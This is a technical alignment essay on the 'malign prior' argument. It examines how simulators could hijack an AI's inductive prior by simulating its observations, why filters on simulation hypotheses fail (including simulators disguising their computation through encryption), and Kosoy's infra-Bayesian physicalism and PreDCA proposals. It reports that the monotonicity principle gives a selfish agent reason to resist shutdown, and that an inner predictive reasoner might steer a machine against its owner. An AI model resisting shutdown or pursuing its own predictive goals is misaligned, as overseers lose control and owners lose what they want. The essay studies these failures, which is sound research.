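A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* tried to state the danger formally. An agent M in a simpler world is malign with respect to an agent A if

p(q | O) < p(q_M,A | O)

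Here O stands for A's observations, q for the real world, and q_M,A for the world in which M has decided to simulate all of A's observations in order to invade A's prior. The inequality is exact, but anyone building a filter on it would need to know which program describes the "real" world and what M's purpose is.

The four definitions below try to replace those words with something a machine could check. They are an original analysis, not proposals from the literature, and so are the cases against them except where a source is named. A filter might remove a hypothesis if, according to it:

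1. a computer is running the agent's world;
2. an intelligent being chose the agent's observations;
3. the apparent laws of physics will later fail;
4. the apparent user does not cause the behaviour the agent sees.

The filter should keep two of the test cases. In the staged lesson, the owner knows the machine is watching and plans what to show it. In the virtual garden, programmers are training the machine to learn what the real owner would want, using a test environment where a script moves an image of the owner.

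The filter should remove the other three. One is the muman, the simulator's puppet. Another is a faithful simulation, whose makers compute the garden and the owner exactly and never interfere. The last comes from *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, which points out that aliens could do this without computers. With so many galaxies available, they could turn some real planets into "zoos" that resemble planets where life evolved naturally, and use nanobots to influence what the inhabitants say.

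| Case | 1. Computer | 2. Chosen observations | 3. Physics fails | 4. User not the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged lesson | kept | wrongly removed | kept | kept |
| Virtual garden | wrongly removed | wrongly removed | wrongly removed | wrongly removed |
| Muman | removed | removed | wrongly kept | removed |
| Faithful simulation | removed | wrongly kept | wrongly kept | wrongly kept |
| Zoo | wrongly kept | removed | wrongly kept | wrongly kept |

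#### A computer running the agent's world

Zoos fall outside this definition because they contain no such computer. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers distinguishing them from natural planets by importance, since one natural Earth will influence more of the universe than one zoo. But the designers would have to know in advance which parts of the universe matter. If their measure gave too much weight to some worthless region of space, the aliens could give the zoos access to it. According to the post, the designers are unlikely to get the measure right before the machine can make predictions.

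The definition could also cover the plain hypothesis that the garden is real. A gardening machine that plans ahead runs a model of the garden on its own computer, so even this hypothesis contains a computer simulating the garden. The designers could exempt rough models, but simulators may use rough models too. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* notes that even a very advanced civilisation could not compute every physical event in its own history, so a realistic simulation of its ancestors would have to be an efficient approximation.

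A better repair is to remove only hypotheses in which the machine's images come from that computer. This spares the machine's own planning model, but it removes the true hypothesis in the virtual garden, where the images do come from such a computer. If the programmers make the scripted owner forget to water the tomatoes to test the machine, it may conclude that she doesn't care about tomatoes, because it cannot consider the true explanation.

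#### A being who chose the observations

An owner who wants to teach the machine will call it over to the tomatoes, prune them slowly and keep it away from the mess in the shed. She is an intelligent being choosing the machine's observations to influence what it values. The designers could limit the rule to beings with bad intentions, but the machine would need to know what counts as bad, which it is still learning. The makers of a faithful simulation, by contrast, choose none of the images. They start the computation, and the simulated physics determines what the machine sees.

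#### Physics that will fail

This definition catches simulators only if they break the laws of nature, which they never have to do. In Wei Dai's version of the argument, they use hidden nanobots, which obey ordinary physics, in a physical reconstruction of the planet. The rule could also stop the machine from learning science. A machine built in 1880 would have had to discard every hypothesis in which Newton's laws fail near the speed of light.

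The filter would also have to compute what a civilisation will eventually decide, because, as Xu argued, the decision to deviate isn't written in the program. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do a given thing. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) describes a related limit on an AI inside a simulation. Unless the AI can query the machine that simulates it, it cannot compute certain facts about how that machine simulates it. The paper also conjectures that the problem of proving that our universe is a simulation is undecidable. A filter doesn't need that proof, since it only sorts hypotheses, but designers can't assume that the AI will be able to check such properties from inside a simulation.

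#### A user who isn't the cause

The fourth definition comes closest to the actual harm, which is that the machine attributes the owner's behaviour to somebody else. That definition removes the muman, but zoo-keepers with enough planets don't need puppets. If one gardener in a million wants the planets left bare, the keepers of a billion gardeners have about a thousand of them to choose from. Each acts for her own reasons, and the keepers only decide which one the machine will watch.

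Conversely, an owner who is away may ask a neighbour to water her tomatoes. He causes the watering, but it is still evidence about her wishes. A finer causal test could probably handle this case, but the virtual garden would be harder, because a script causes everything the apparent owner does.

Joining the definitions with "and" or "or" will not solve the problem, because the virtual garden meets all four and any such combination will remove it too. The virtual garden differs from the muman in that the machine ought to listen to the programmers and not to Mu. A filter that exempted simulations run by the programmers would need to identify the programmers, and a simulator can imitate them as easily as it can imitate an owner.

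### Programs with the same output

Even with a definition that sorted all five cases correctly, the filter would have to apply it to programs, and a program's predictions may not show which case the program belongs to.

Suppose program A computes the physics of the garden's universe and reads the camera. Program B computes another universe, in which a civilisation's computer simulates the garden's universe, and reads the simulated camera. If the civilisation never interferes with the simulation, A and B will always print the same images, so no test that compares their predictions can tell them apart.

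The filter therefore has to examine how each program computes its output. This is hard because B consists of a few lines of physics and a rule for reading the output, with no component labelled as the simulators' computer. The civilisation and its computer appear only as patterns in what B calculates over an enormous number of steps.

Simulators who expect a filter can disguise those patterns, for example by running the garden in encrypted form. Even human cryptographers know ways to compute on encrypted data. The disguise need not make B longer, because the civilisation would devise it as the program ran, just as it would work out when to deviate.

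When the simulators live in our own universe, the filter can't remove their world without also removing the owner, because the same physics and starting state produce both the real garden and the copy. It would have to filter bridge rules instead, based on which of two places in that world counts as real.

Other programs may not represent simulators. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of a program that outputs whatever a good method of reasoning under uncertainty would predict, given certain laws of physics. Such a program can be short and fast and still conclude that Earth is probably in a zoo. A commenter asked whether the program would have to simulate the aliens to predict what they would make the zoo's inhabitants say. Needing to simulate them may be a serious obstacle to predicting the next image, but a value learner can be misled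 without that prediction.

### Agents without a list of hypotheses

Designers could in principle cross programs off an ideal Solomonoff agent's list, but no machine that anyone could build has such a list. Christiano's *Better priors as a safety problem* describes fitting a neural network as implicitly using a "wrong" prior. The network learns some patterns more readily than others, which acts as a prior, but nobody has written that prior down as separate hypotheses with weights. To delete the simulation hypotheses, designers would have to find them among the network's parameters, where they may not exist separately.

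The commenter who questioned Kosoy about metacosmology doubted that programmers could shape an AI's hypotheses so finely. He thought that the human genome doesn't specify one kind of bridge rule over another, and that if people have bridge rules at all, these emerge from a complicated mixture of learning algorithms and experience. Kosoy replied that programmers do control the hypothesis space, because they write specific code that works well for some hypotheses and badly for others. She is right that this is control, but a filter needs precise control. The designers would have to know that their code handles muman hypotheses badly and virtual gardens well.

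Penalizing computation is a cruder control that needs no definition of a simulation. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* notes that a large enough convolutional neural network has the same problem as Solomonoff's method. Such a network applies one small set of parameters across an image, much as the Game of Life applies one rule to every cell, and it can simulate the Game of Life. The post reports Christiano's view that networks without this sharing are probably benign, because each computational step needs its own parameters. Simulating a billion steps of another universe's history would then take at least a billion parameters, whereas a universal machine needs only a few lines of code. But the same penalty applies to any long calculation about the garden, and large networks today generally do share parameters.

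A machine can also rederive a hypothesis that the filter deleted. The Oracle in Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* reasons from how easily someone could copy it, without consulting a list of programs. The gardening machine could likewise rebuild the hypothesis from facts that no designer would want to delete, such as that computers exist, that they can run programs like it, and that the universe is large. To prevent this, the designers would have to restrict what the machine reasons about or what it does with its conclusions, which a filter on hypotheses does not do.

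### The atheist prior

Kosoy has considered what she calls an "atheist prior", which designers would build from knowledge of metacosmology, though she has doubts about it. This might avoid the problem of inspecting programs. If researchers knew which simple universes produce simulators and what those simulators do, they could lower the weight of the corresponding simulation hypotheses in advance. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the simulation hypothesis led by 262 bits, so a penalty of 300 bits would put the plain hypothesis ahead by 38.

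Deciding what to penalise is difficult. Our own universe may be a simple one that produces intelligent life, and its inhabitants already talk about running simulations. A penalty on every universe of this kind would also fall on the plain hypothesis. The designers could penalise such a universe only when it is combined with an output channel that its inhabitants control. But the inhabitants of a universe also built and control the garden camera, so the designers would still have to define how it differs from such a channel.

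The list of penalised universes would also have to be nearly complete. Suppose a thousand universes contribute equally to the simulators' lead of 262 bits, and the researchers find all but one. The remaining universe has a thousandth of the original weight, or about 10 bits less, so its simulators still lead by 252 bits. The machine might discover that universe if it became better at metacosmology than the people who wrote its prior.

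### What a filter would cost if the world were simulated

So far the simulation hypothesis has gained its weight from the agent's point of view. In Kosoy's example of the physical constants, it would instead gain weight by explaining exact values that no other theory does.

Suppose physicists have measured a constant to 40 bits and no theory accounts for any of them. A program for the plain hypothesis has to list all 40. If a simulation hypothesis yields the same bits without listing them, the measurement favours it by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. A machine that started with odds of a million to one against being in a simulation should now accept odds of about a million to one in favour. If a filter sets the probability to zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero times a trillion is zero. The 300-bit penalty would outweigh seven such discoveries combined.

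Philosophers have already proposed weaker evidence of this kind. *Universe creation on a computer* examines whether the density parameter, which compares the density of the universe with a critical value, could test the hypothesis that our universe is a program. *Simulations all the way up!* argues that the apparent fine-tuning of the constants, which many people take as evidence for God, should instead lead atheists to believe that we live in a computer simulation. But fine-tuning only means that the constants fall within a range suitable for life, which a multiverse might also explain. Kosoy's example requires exact values that nothing else can explain, and nobody has found any.

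This evidence would be available to the milkmaid, unlike the argument that persuades the Holy One, because anyone in Bayaria could measure the constant. A good filter would remove the weight that a simulation hypothesis gains from the agent's point of view but keep the weight it gains by explaining physics, whereas deleting the hypothesis would remove both.

If the owner did live in a simulation, a filtered machine would still serve her, as she wants, but it could not help her with anything that depended on knowing her world was simulated. For example, if the theory that explained the constants also predicted that the simulators would soon switch her world off, she would presumably want to know, and the machine could not warn her.

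A filter might also remove a reason for a hostile AI to behave well. *Alignment by default* responds to Yudkowsky's estimate that a superintelligence enclosing the Sun in solar collectors would lose only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Yudkowsky did not think this small loss was grounds for hope. The post suggests that the superintelligence would probably assign a probability much higher than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to being in a simulation whose makers are testing whether it spares its creators. If it would lose everything by failing the test, a probability above about one in 2.2 billion would be enough to make it leave the gap. A perfect filter would make that probability zero, so the AI would lose this reason to spare anyone.

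## Hypotheses about physics instead of the agent's own inputs

A filter has to recognise simulation hypotheses before it can remove them. Kosoy's approach leaves them in and tries to remove the cause of their advantage. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the plain hypothesis took 800 bits, 600 of them to pick out one camera. If designers could stop counting those 600 bits against it, they might never have to define a simulation. Kosoy has tried two ways of doing this. One gives bridge rules their own allowance of bits, and the other uses hypotheses that contain no bridge rule.

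### A separate budget for the bridge rule

Kosoy sketched the first idea in a comment thread with Christiano. It relies on physics and bridge rules being difficult in opposite ways. The laws of physics are probably short but take an enormous amount of computation to run. A rule for finding a camera and reading its pixels may take many bits to write but very little computation to apply. The universal prior charges for length in both cases, whereas Kosoy's prior draws the two parts separately:

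1. Draw a program from the universal prior to compute the physics.
2. Draw a whole number n from a distribution that favours very large numbers, such as one proportional to n^(−1−α) with α close to zero.
3. Build a random finite automaton with n states. This is a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between its states according to a fixed table.
4. Feed the program's output through the automaton. The result is the agent's predicted observations.

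With α = 0.01, the automaton has more than a million states about 87% of the time. Most hypotheses therefore have a huge bridge rule whether they need one or not, so simulators should gain little by making their own bridge rules simple. Kosoy thought it should be possible to prove that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar beliefs as α approaches zero.

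Christiano once considered something similar and ran into trouble with "giant" universes. A few lines of code can run every possible program in parallel, so the garden will appear somewhere in the output. If complexity in the bridge rule carries no penalty, the automaton can pick the garden out of that output, and the physics no longer explains anything.

Kosoy answered that complexity in the automaton does have a cost. Suppose that picking out the right program takes n particular states, and that the random automaton has m states, where m is much larger than n. There are about m^n ways to assign the n roles to states. Each of these states has two outgoing arrows, one for each input bit, and all 2n arrows must point to the right place, which happens with probability m^(−2n). Multiplying the two gives

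m^n · m^(−2n) = m^(−n)

Writing n bits into the physics program lowers a hypothesis's probability by a factor of only 2^n. For n = 100 and m = 1,000,000, the penalty is 100 bits if the information is in the program and about 1,993 bits if it is in the automaton, so a hypothesis that moves its complexity into the automaton becomes far less probable.

The same estimate seems to count against the device itself, because the garden camera's bridge rule must also specify particular states, at about 20 bits each in this example. If a simulator's output channel requires fewer of them, the simulator is still favored, perhaps by more than before. The theorem Kosoy hoped for would have to show that this doesn't happen.

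Christiano worried more generally that bridge rules are only one way the universal prior is predictably bad. For example, it also depends on a choice of programming language and gives no extra weight to important decisions. He was "kind of scared" of trying to write down the right prior, because an attacker might be able to exploit a single remaining gap. Kosoy thinks most gaps are harmless. A bias in the prior favours simulators whose own universe fits the bias, but those simulators will tend to share it and target universes that also fit it, which makes them less of a threat to ours.

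Christiano would prefer an agent that reasons as well as anyone inside its hypotheses. If a simulator can notice that some decisions matter more than others, the agent should notice it too and give its own situation the same extra weight. This approach would not require a list of gaps, but nobody in the exchange knew how to build such an agent.

### Reasoning with sets of probabilities

Kosoy's second, much more ambitious idea appeared in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which she published with Alexander Appel in 2021. They regard the long bridge rule as one symptom of a deeper fault in Cartesian agents. Another symptom appears when someone throws a towel over the machine's camera. If an agent's hypotheses are about pixels, "the laws of physics change once every pixel is black" is only slightly longer than the ordinary laws, so the agent has to take it seriously. Stated in terms of atoms, the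 same hypothesis would be extremely complicated, because nothing in physics singles out that camera.

A physicalist agent has to describe a world that contains it and is much larger than it is, so the agent can't hold a complete description. Kosoy and Appel therefore start from infra-Bayesianism, their earlier theory for agents with incomplete hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each option by its worst expected result across the set.

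Suppose the gardening machine can only narrow the chance of frost tonight to between 10% and 40%. Covering the seedlings means a loss of 3, and frost on uncovered seedlings means a loss of 10. An agent that estimated the chance at 25% would expect to lose 2.5 by leaving them uncovered, so it would not cover them. The infra-Bayesian machine uses the worst case, an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it covers them.

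In the 2022 interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy gave the example of a stream of bits in which the even bits follow a rule that the agent has considered, while the odd bits follow nothing in its prior. An agent that wrongly treats the odd bits as fair coin flips can make so many errors on them that it never learns the rule for the even bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can still learn that rule because it assumes nothing about the odd bits.

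### Which programs the world runs

A physicalist hypothesis describes both the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs. Each hypothesis may describe the physical state in its own terms, such as particles or quantum fields. The set of possible states is Φ, and Γ is the set of all ways to assign an output to every program the agent cares about. Only one of these assignments is correct for every program, but an agent with limited computing power can't tell which.

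A hypothesis Θ is a set of joint beliefs about Γ and Φ. Each belief is a contribution, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than one. The set also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members, and every mixture of its members. For instance, a hypothesis might be that the number on a calculator's screen matches the output of a certain program, whatever that output is. It does not specify what the agent will see.

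Kosoy and Appel recover the agent's observations with a mathematical operation called the bridge transform, which identifies the programs the physical world runs. They count the world as running a program if the world would look different had the program given a different output.

The transform adds a third item to each pair of an assignment y and a physical state x. This is a set α of assignments, namely all those compatible with what physics reveals about programs. If every assignment in α gives a program the same output, the world runs that program. A contribution θ over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

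1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ((s × id)_* θ)) belongs to Θ.

In the second condition, (s × id)_* replaces y with s(y) and leaves α and x unchanged. The operation χ then deletes every triple in which s(y) lies outside α, and pr drops α. If we change the facts about programs in any way that physics would not reveal, the hypothesis must still allow the result.

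#### One program and one bit

In a simple example, there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the world consists of one bit. Γ then has two members, 0 and 1. The world runs the program if α is {0} or {1}, since the output can then be inferred from the physics, but not if α is {0, 1}, which leaves both outputs possible.

Suppose first that the bit always equals the program's output, and that the hypothesis leaves the output completely open. The triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) represents output 0, a program that the world does not run, and bit 0. Suppose s changes 0 to 1. The new output is still in {0, 1}, so χ deletes nothing, and dropping α leaves output 1 with bit 0. The hypothesis excludes that combination, so the triple fails. In the triple (0, {0}, 0), the world does run the program. The same change gives output 1, which lies outside {0}, so χ deletes the triple and leaves an empty contribution,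 which belongs to every hypothesis. The triple passes under this and every other choice of s, so physics runs the program in this world.

Now suppose the bit is always 0, whatever the program outputs. The triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) passes this time because the hypothesis allows output 1 with bit 0, so the world need not be running the program. But (0, {0}, 0) also passes, for the same reason as before, so the transform does not rule out that the world is running it.

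| Triple with output 0 and bit 0 | Bit equals output | Bit is always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| World runs the program | allowed | allowed |
| World does not run the program | ruled out | allowed |

In an intermediate case, the bit might match the output 80% of the time. The two possible outputs then lead to distributions of 80/20 and 20/80, which overlap by 40%, so the transform allows a probability of at most 40% that the world isn't running the program.

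The example also shows why the agent needs sets of distributions. If the hypothesis had assigned probability 1 to the output being 0, the triple for a program that isn't running would have failed even with a constant bit, because changing the output would contradict the hypothesis. Any program whose result the agent already knew would then count as running. In Kosoy's example, an ordinary Bayesian asked whether the universe is running 2 + 2 would always have to answer yes.

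### Finding the agent and choosing a policy

The agent uses its own source code to locate itself. For each history of observations and actions, there is a program that computes what the agent would do next. For example, one computes whether the gardening machine would water the tomatoes after seeing a dry bed. If the bed ends up wet when the output is "water" and stays dry when it isn't, the world runs that program. On the physicalist account, this is what it means for the machine to exist and see a dry bed, so the hypothesis doesn't need to specify where the camera is.

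Kosoy told Filan that on this account there is no fact about how many copies of an agent see the same history. She asked whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors runs one copy or two, and whether a computer with thicker wires runs more. A physicalist agent considers only whether the world runs its program on a given history, so a million simulations of the machine with identical memories count no more than one. This removes the basis for the counting in Matolcsi's story about the Oracle, but simulators might still exist and care what the machine does.

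The agent then chooses a policy, which says what it will do after each history. A loss function L assigns a number to each pair (y, α), with lower numbers for better results. The loss of a policy π is

L(π) = max over θ of Σ θ(y, α) · L(y, α)

where θ ranges over the contributions in the transformed prior that are consistent with the agent following π. The agent picks the policy with the lowest worst-case loss. Kosoy describes this as a version of UDT with more detail about what the utility function takes as its input.

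An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent differs from the simplest version of UDT in how it handles false memories. If someone started a copy of the machine with memories of events that never took place, a standard updateless agent would choose for that copy too. Kosoy and Appel point out, however, that an agent can't learn anything unless it trusts its memory. Their agent treats a copy's action as under its control only if the world also ran the agent on every earlier stage of the same history. Simulators who invent a past for the machine therefore lose their influence over it, but those in Wei Dai's version of the argument may keep theirs, because they start from a state whose history someone has already run. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls this definition tentative and supports it with only one result.

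#### The bridge rule inside the utility function

Simulators could still influence a physicalist agent through its goal. The agent's owner may care about gardens while the agent's hypotheses are about quantum fields, so the agent needs a way to translate fields into gardens. Kosoy and Appel note that this translation is essentially another bridge rule. Simulators could encode a description of the target universe, in terms of whatever the agent values, in the simplest features of their own universe, and the rule for reading it would again be short.

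They avoid this by letting the agent care only about computations. An agent that wants a garden wants the world to run the computations that some theory of gardens describes. Kosoy acknowledges the drawback that such an agent does not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. An owner who wants tomatoes to eat may not accept a simulated garden. Simulators with plenty of computing power could also reward the agent with simulated gardens, which weakens the protection that high stakes give to an agent with a known goal.

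### The monotonicity condition

In the toy example, the transform could not rule out that the world was running the program, even when the bit never changed. The same is true in general. Kosoy and Appel explain that a closer look at the world might always reveal finer detail that depends on the program, and they want the agent's beliefs to stay consistent with whatever turns up.

The agent judges every policy by its worst case. If it wants the world not to run some program, the worst case is always that the world runs it, and no policy can change that, so the preference has no effect. Kosoy and Appel prove that any loss function gives the same results as one in which running more programs never increases the loss. They call this requirement the monotonicity principle.

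In the comments on the essay, Kosoy gave the example of an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent may rank these two experiences as it likes, but it must rank a world in which it has neither as the worst and a world in which it has both as the best.

Under the same rule, the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never do harm, however miserable its inhabitants. Yet most people can imagine a world so bad that it would be better if nothing existed. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is its own death, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down, as Kosoy and Appel note. This is a problem for the owner of the garden, who was relying on a switch.

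Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses. The first is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. The second is that something is wrong with the formalism. The third is that an agent may never be able to rule out an afterlife, so death need not rank as the worst outcome. The fourth is that people should accept the conclusion. They argue that an aligned AI with this restriction would usually do close to what its user wants, since things have already gone badly wrong if the only choice left is between destruction and something worse. One exception they mention is an AI that serves several users by creating a separate world for each, where Alice's world contains atrocities against Bob. In a review about a year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

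*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) proposes a new "conservative" bridge transform, and its author credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics. The new transform keeps only those results of the old one in which physics reveals as little as possible about programs, then adds what is needed to keep the set consistent. In the toy example with a constant bit, the old transform allowed both answers, but the new one allows only the answer that the world isn't running the program. An agent that uses the new transform can want a program not to run and know that it has prevented the program from running.

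The post proves that the new transform produces well-formed hypotheses, that applying it a second time changes nothing, and that it can produce every hypothesis of the relevant kind, including ones in which certain programs aren't running. It also identifies a loss, which is that more information can introduce a possibility the agent had excluded, when it should only remove possibilities. For example, suppose the agent begins with no idea of the program's output and a world with only one possible state. The conservative transform then implies that the world does not run the program. Fixing the output makes the hypothesis more specific, but the transform then implies that the world does run the program.

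In 2021, Kosoy and Appel described a very similar construction as a "cheap way to escape monotonicity" and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Whether it does is unknown because the theory of learning is still missing. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies this as the biggest remaining gap.

### How much of the simulators' lead remains

Kosoy and Appel claim that, for their agent, simulation hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, because the true hypothesis no longer needs the added complexity of a bridge rule. They do not claim that the agent is immune to acausal attacks, but the change could make other defences workable, such as a rule that lets the agent act only when its probable hypotheses agree.

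The earlier invented numbers give a rough idea of what changes. The plain hypothesis drops from 800 bits to the 200 for its physics. The simulation hypothesis no longer needs an output channel. If that took 16 of the 128 bits, 112 are left for the outer universe, plus 10 because only one civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt. It also has to predict the laws of physics that the machine observes. Simulators who ran the machine in worlds with every kind of law would give it no reason to expect ours, so add t bits for singling out our laws among the worlds they run:

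plain: 200

simulation: 112 + 10 + t

If knowing about the outer universe doesn't help to specify our laws, t is about 200 and the plain hypothesis leads by 122 bits. If it helps enough to reduce t to 40, the simulation hypothesis leads by 38 bits. The two hypotheses are equal at t = 78. With bridge rules, the simulation hypothesis led by 262 bits.

Kosoy essentially asked Christiano what a malign hypothesis explains about the laws of physics that the true one doesn't, once the bridge rules are gone. Her example of the physical constants would be an answer, but nobody has found such a case.

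Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules takes away one of the simulators' advantages but doubted that this was enough. A rule that waits for agreement fails once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so he estimated that the good hypothesis has to come within about 30 bits of them. In the example, a lead of 38 bits would be too large. Simulators also still benefit from concentrating on the agents whose decisions matter most, so he favoured a decision-theoretic approach.

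Kosoy replied that her theory more or less is such an approach, since a physicalist agent has no expectations about its own experiences that could be corrupted, only an equation for evaluating policies. Christiano wondered what physicalism added, since he thought any approach that evaluates policies by their consequences would work. They did not resolve this.

He had made an exception for agents whose utility function comes from induction on their experiences, which includes the value learner. The formula for evaluating a policy starts from a known loss function L. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* lists uncertainty about the loss function as a problem for future research, because it would add another variable to every hypothesis and the bridge transform would have to handle it. The published theory therefore describes a machine whose loss function is already known, which was the easier kind to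 protect. One advantage for value learning is that the loss function does not refer to the agent's own camera or limbs, so an owner and a machine with quite different senses could in principle share one.

Christiano also observed that removing bridge rules doesn't address Wentworth's two exceptions to the prediction guarantee, which are worlds that contain a second Solomonoff predictor and worlds that react to the first one's output. He is right about the bridge rules, but the theory also uses infra-Bayesianism, which is meant to handle worlds that an agent can't fully describe, including worlds that contain predictors of the agent. Wentworth thought it might be the kind of solution he had in mind. Whether it restores a useful guarantee depends on theorems about learning that nobody has yet proved for physicalist agents.

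#### What the theorems cover

The proofs in the 2021 essay concern the bridge transform itself, and only for finite sets of programs and physical states. They show, among other things, that a more informative hypothesis produces a more informative transform. They also show that if a boundary between agent and environment exists, and nothing else in the world runs the agent's program, the physicalist calculation gives each policy the same loss as the older Cartesian one.

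None of these results is about simulators. Kosoy and Appel did not define a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, although Kosoy told Filan that it wouldn't be hard to construct one. Without such a prior, the claim that malign hypotheses lose most of their advantage remains an informal argument about description lengths. Kosoy also suspects that a physicalist user and a physicalist AI would converge on the same beliefs, but she has neither stated this precisely nor proved it.

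The missing theory of learning would consist mainly of regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than one that knew the truth from the start. Kosoy expects a simple bound to hold when the agent can, with little loss, run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in. A sketch in the forum discussion offers less hope for learning physics in general, because a world may contain traps, which are actions whose damage nobody can undo. The sketch instead describes an agent that learns facts about computable mathematics, which is safe if running a computation has no side effects.

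The physics is also incomplete, because the original theory describes worlds with definite states and our universe is quantum. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the framework to quantum mechanics but calls it "somewhat tentative".

### An agent that learns physicalism by itself

Designers might hope to avoid this mathematics by building an ordinary Cartesian agent and letting it discover that it is part of the physical world, much as humans seem to have done. Kosoy thinks such an agent can do this, but possibly in a dangerous way.

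A Cartesian agent's hypotheses are programs that predict its observations. One of these programs could contain a physicalist agent, whose goal would be something like making its own predictions as probable as possible. This inner agent would reason about the world from the outside, work out where the Cartesian agent's camera is, and predict the images well enough for the Cartesian agent to rely on it. Kosoy speculates that people do physics this way. The inner agent must be computationally simpler than the mind that contains it, which makes the method inefficient. This might help explain why humanity took so long to give up the idea that the Earth is at the centre of the universe.

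A result in the 2021 essay suggests that such a program would not gain influence quickly. A Cartesian hypothesis that expresses physicalism must include the agent's own source code, which is long for an intelligent agent with the universal prior. The agent would therefore assign physicalism a low probability at first and need a lot of data to accept it.

Once the inner agent had won, it would help against simulators, because it would not be vulnerable to short bridge rules in the same way. But the machine would then be relying on a reasoner whose goal has nothing to do with the owner's wishes. If that goal is for its predictions to succeed, the reasoner might steer the machine towards leaving the garden empty, even without a simulator, because bare soil is easier to predict than a bed of tomatoes. If two machines each developed an inner physicalist, the two might have different goals, because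 each would be trying to make a different set of predictions succeed.

Kosoy called this "out of the frying pan and into the fire". She also warned that the idea was not yet fully formed, that she might be confused about it, and that she had not worked out a detailed example.

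## Identifying the user inside each hypothesis

The physicalist agent in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* starts with a known loss function, but the gardening machine has to learn its own. Kosoy's protocol for a machine in that position is PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). For each hypothesis about the universe, the machine looks for the person who would be its user if that hypothesis were true, and works out what she wants. In Dewey's rule, this supplies the term P(U | w, h), the probability of a utility function in a given world.

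Kosoy outlined the protocol in a forum comment and then in a talk. A write-up of the talk by carado, *PreDCA*, gives the formulas and stresses that they define what the machine should aim for, not which algorithms it should run. For every hypothesis in its prior, the machine would

1. detect its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing;
2. classify them, discarding the hypothesis if one of them looks like a simulator, and decide which of them is the user;
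3. assist the user, by inferring her utility function and counting it in the choice of a policy.

### What makes a program an agent

The bridge transform tells the machine which programs a world runs, but not which of those programs are agents. For this Kosoy compares what a program does with what a random policy would do in its place. If G is a program, G* the policy it follows and U a utility function, its g-factor is

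g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(G*) ]

where π is a random policy. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G by the standard of U, then g is 10 bits. The probability that G has the utility function U is then proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(G*) ] = 2^(g(G | U) − K(U))

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. A program probably wants something if it is good at getting it and the thing is simple to describe. The difference g − K also measures how much of an agent the program is. A garden table is perfect at being exactly that table, but a utility function that rewards this has to describe the whole table, so the table gets no credit for it.

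Here is how three explanations of the gardener might compare, with invented numbers:

| What she wants | g | K | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| To do exactly what she does | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Dead tomatoes | 0 | 42 | −42 |

The first explanation outweighs the second by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The second and third resemble the absurd accounts of a person that Mindermann and Armstrong, who allowed any planner, could not exclude by simplicity alone. Kosoy's measure excludes both explanations because it assumes that an agent is good at pursuing its goal, which is the kind of normative assumption Mindermann and Armstrong said designers would have to add.

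The measure does not always determine a single utility function. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a certain sense. When a reader questioned this, Kosoy agreed in the comments that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", though she suggested ways to repair it. Suppose the owner would never burn down her greenhouse. She would act the same if her utility function were changed to give zero value to everything after a greenhouse fire. But the changed function would mislead a machine deciding whether to burn the greenhouse to stop a plant disease.

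Real people are also far from ideal, which makes the inference less exact. Kosoy points out that the machine can recover the utility function almost perfectly only from an agent that already pursues it as well as possible, and such an agent wouldn't need the machine's help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more competently. She proposes giving the machine more computing power than the user, but she has not shown that the benefit would outweigh the errors.

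### Who came before the machine

According to a hypothesis Θ, an agent H is a precursor of the machine G if H could have prevented G's source code from running by following some policy σ. The woman who switched the machine on is a precursor because she could have left it off. Her cat is also a precursor because it could have chewed through the power cable, and any aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago are precursors too.

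This definition stops the machine from choosing a more convenient user. Anything that exists only because of the machine's actions cannot be a precursor, so the machine can't build an easily satisfied robot and serve that instead. The machine also gains nothing by changing what the owner wants, because the protocol uses the owner as she was before the machine could influence her.

The definition has trouble with the most obvious precursors. If Θ already specifies that the owner switches the machine on, assuming that she doesn't switch it on would contradict Θ, and the calculation returns an empty result instead of a world without the machine. Kosoy proposes also testing vaguer versions of Θ, which leave open whether the owner switches it on and take few extra bits to describe. Kosoy still lists possible conceptual holes in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns.

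### Telling the user from a simulator

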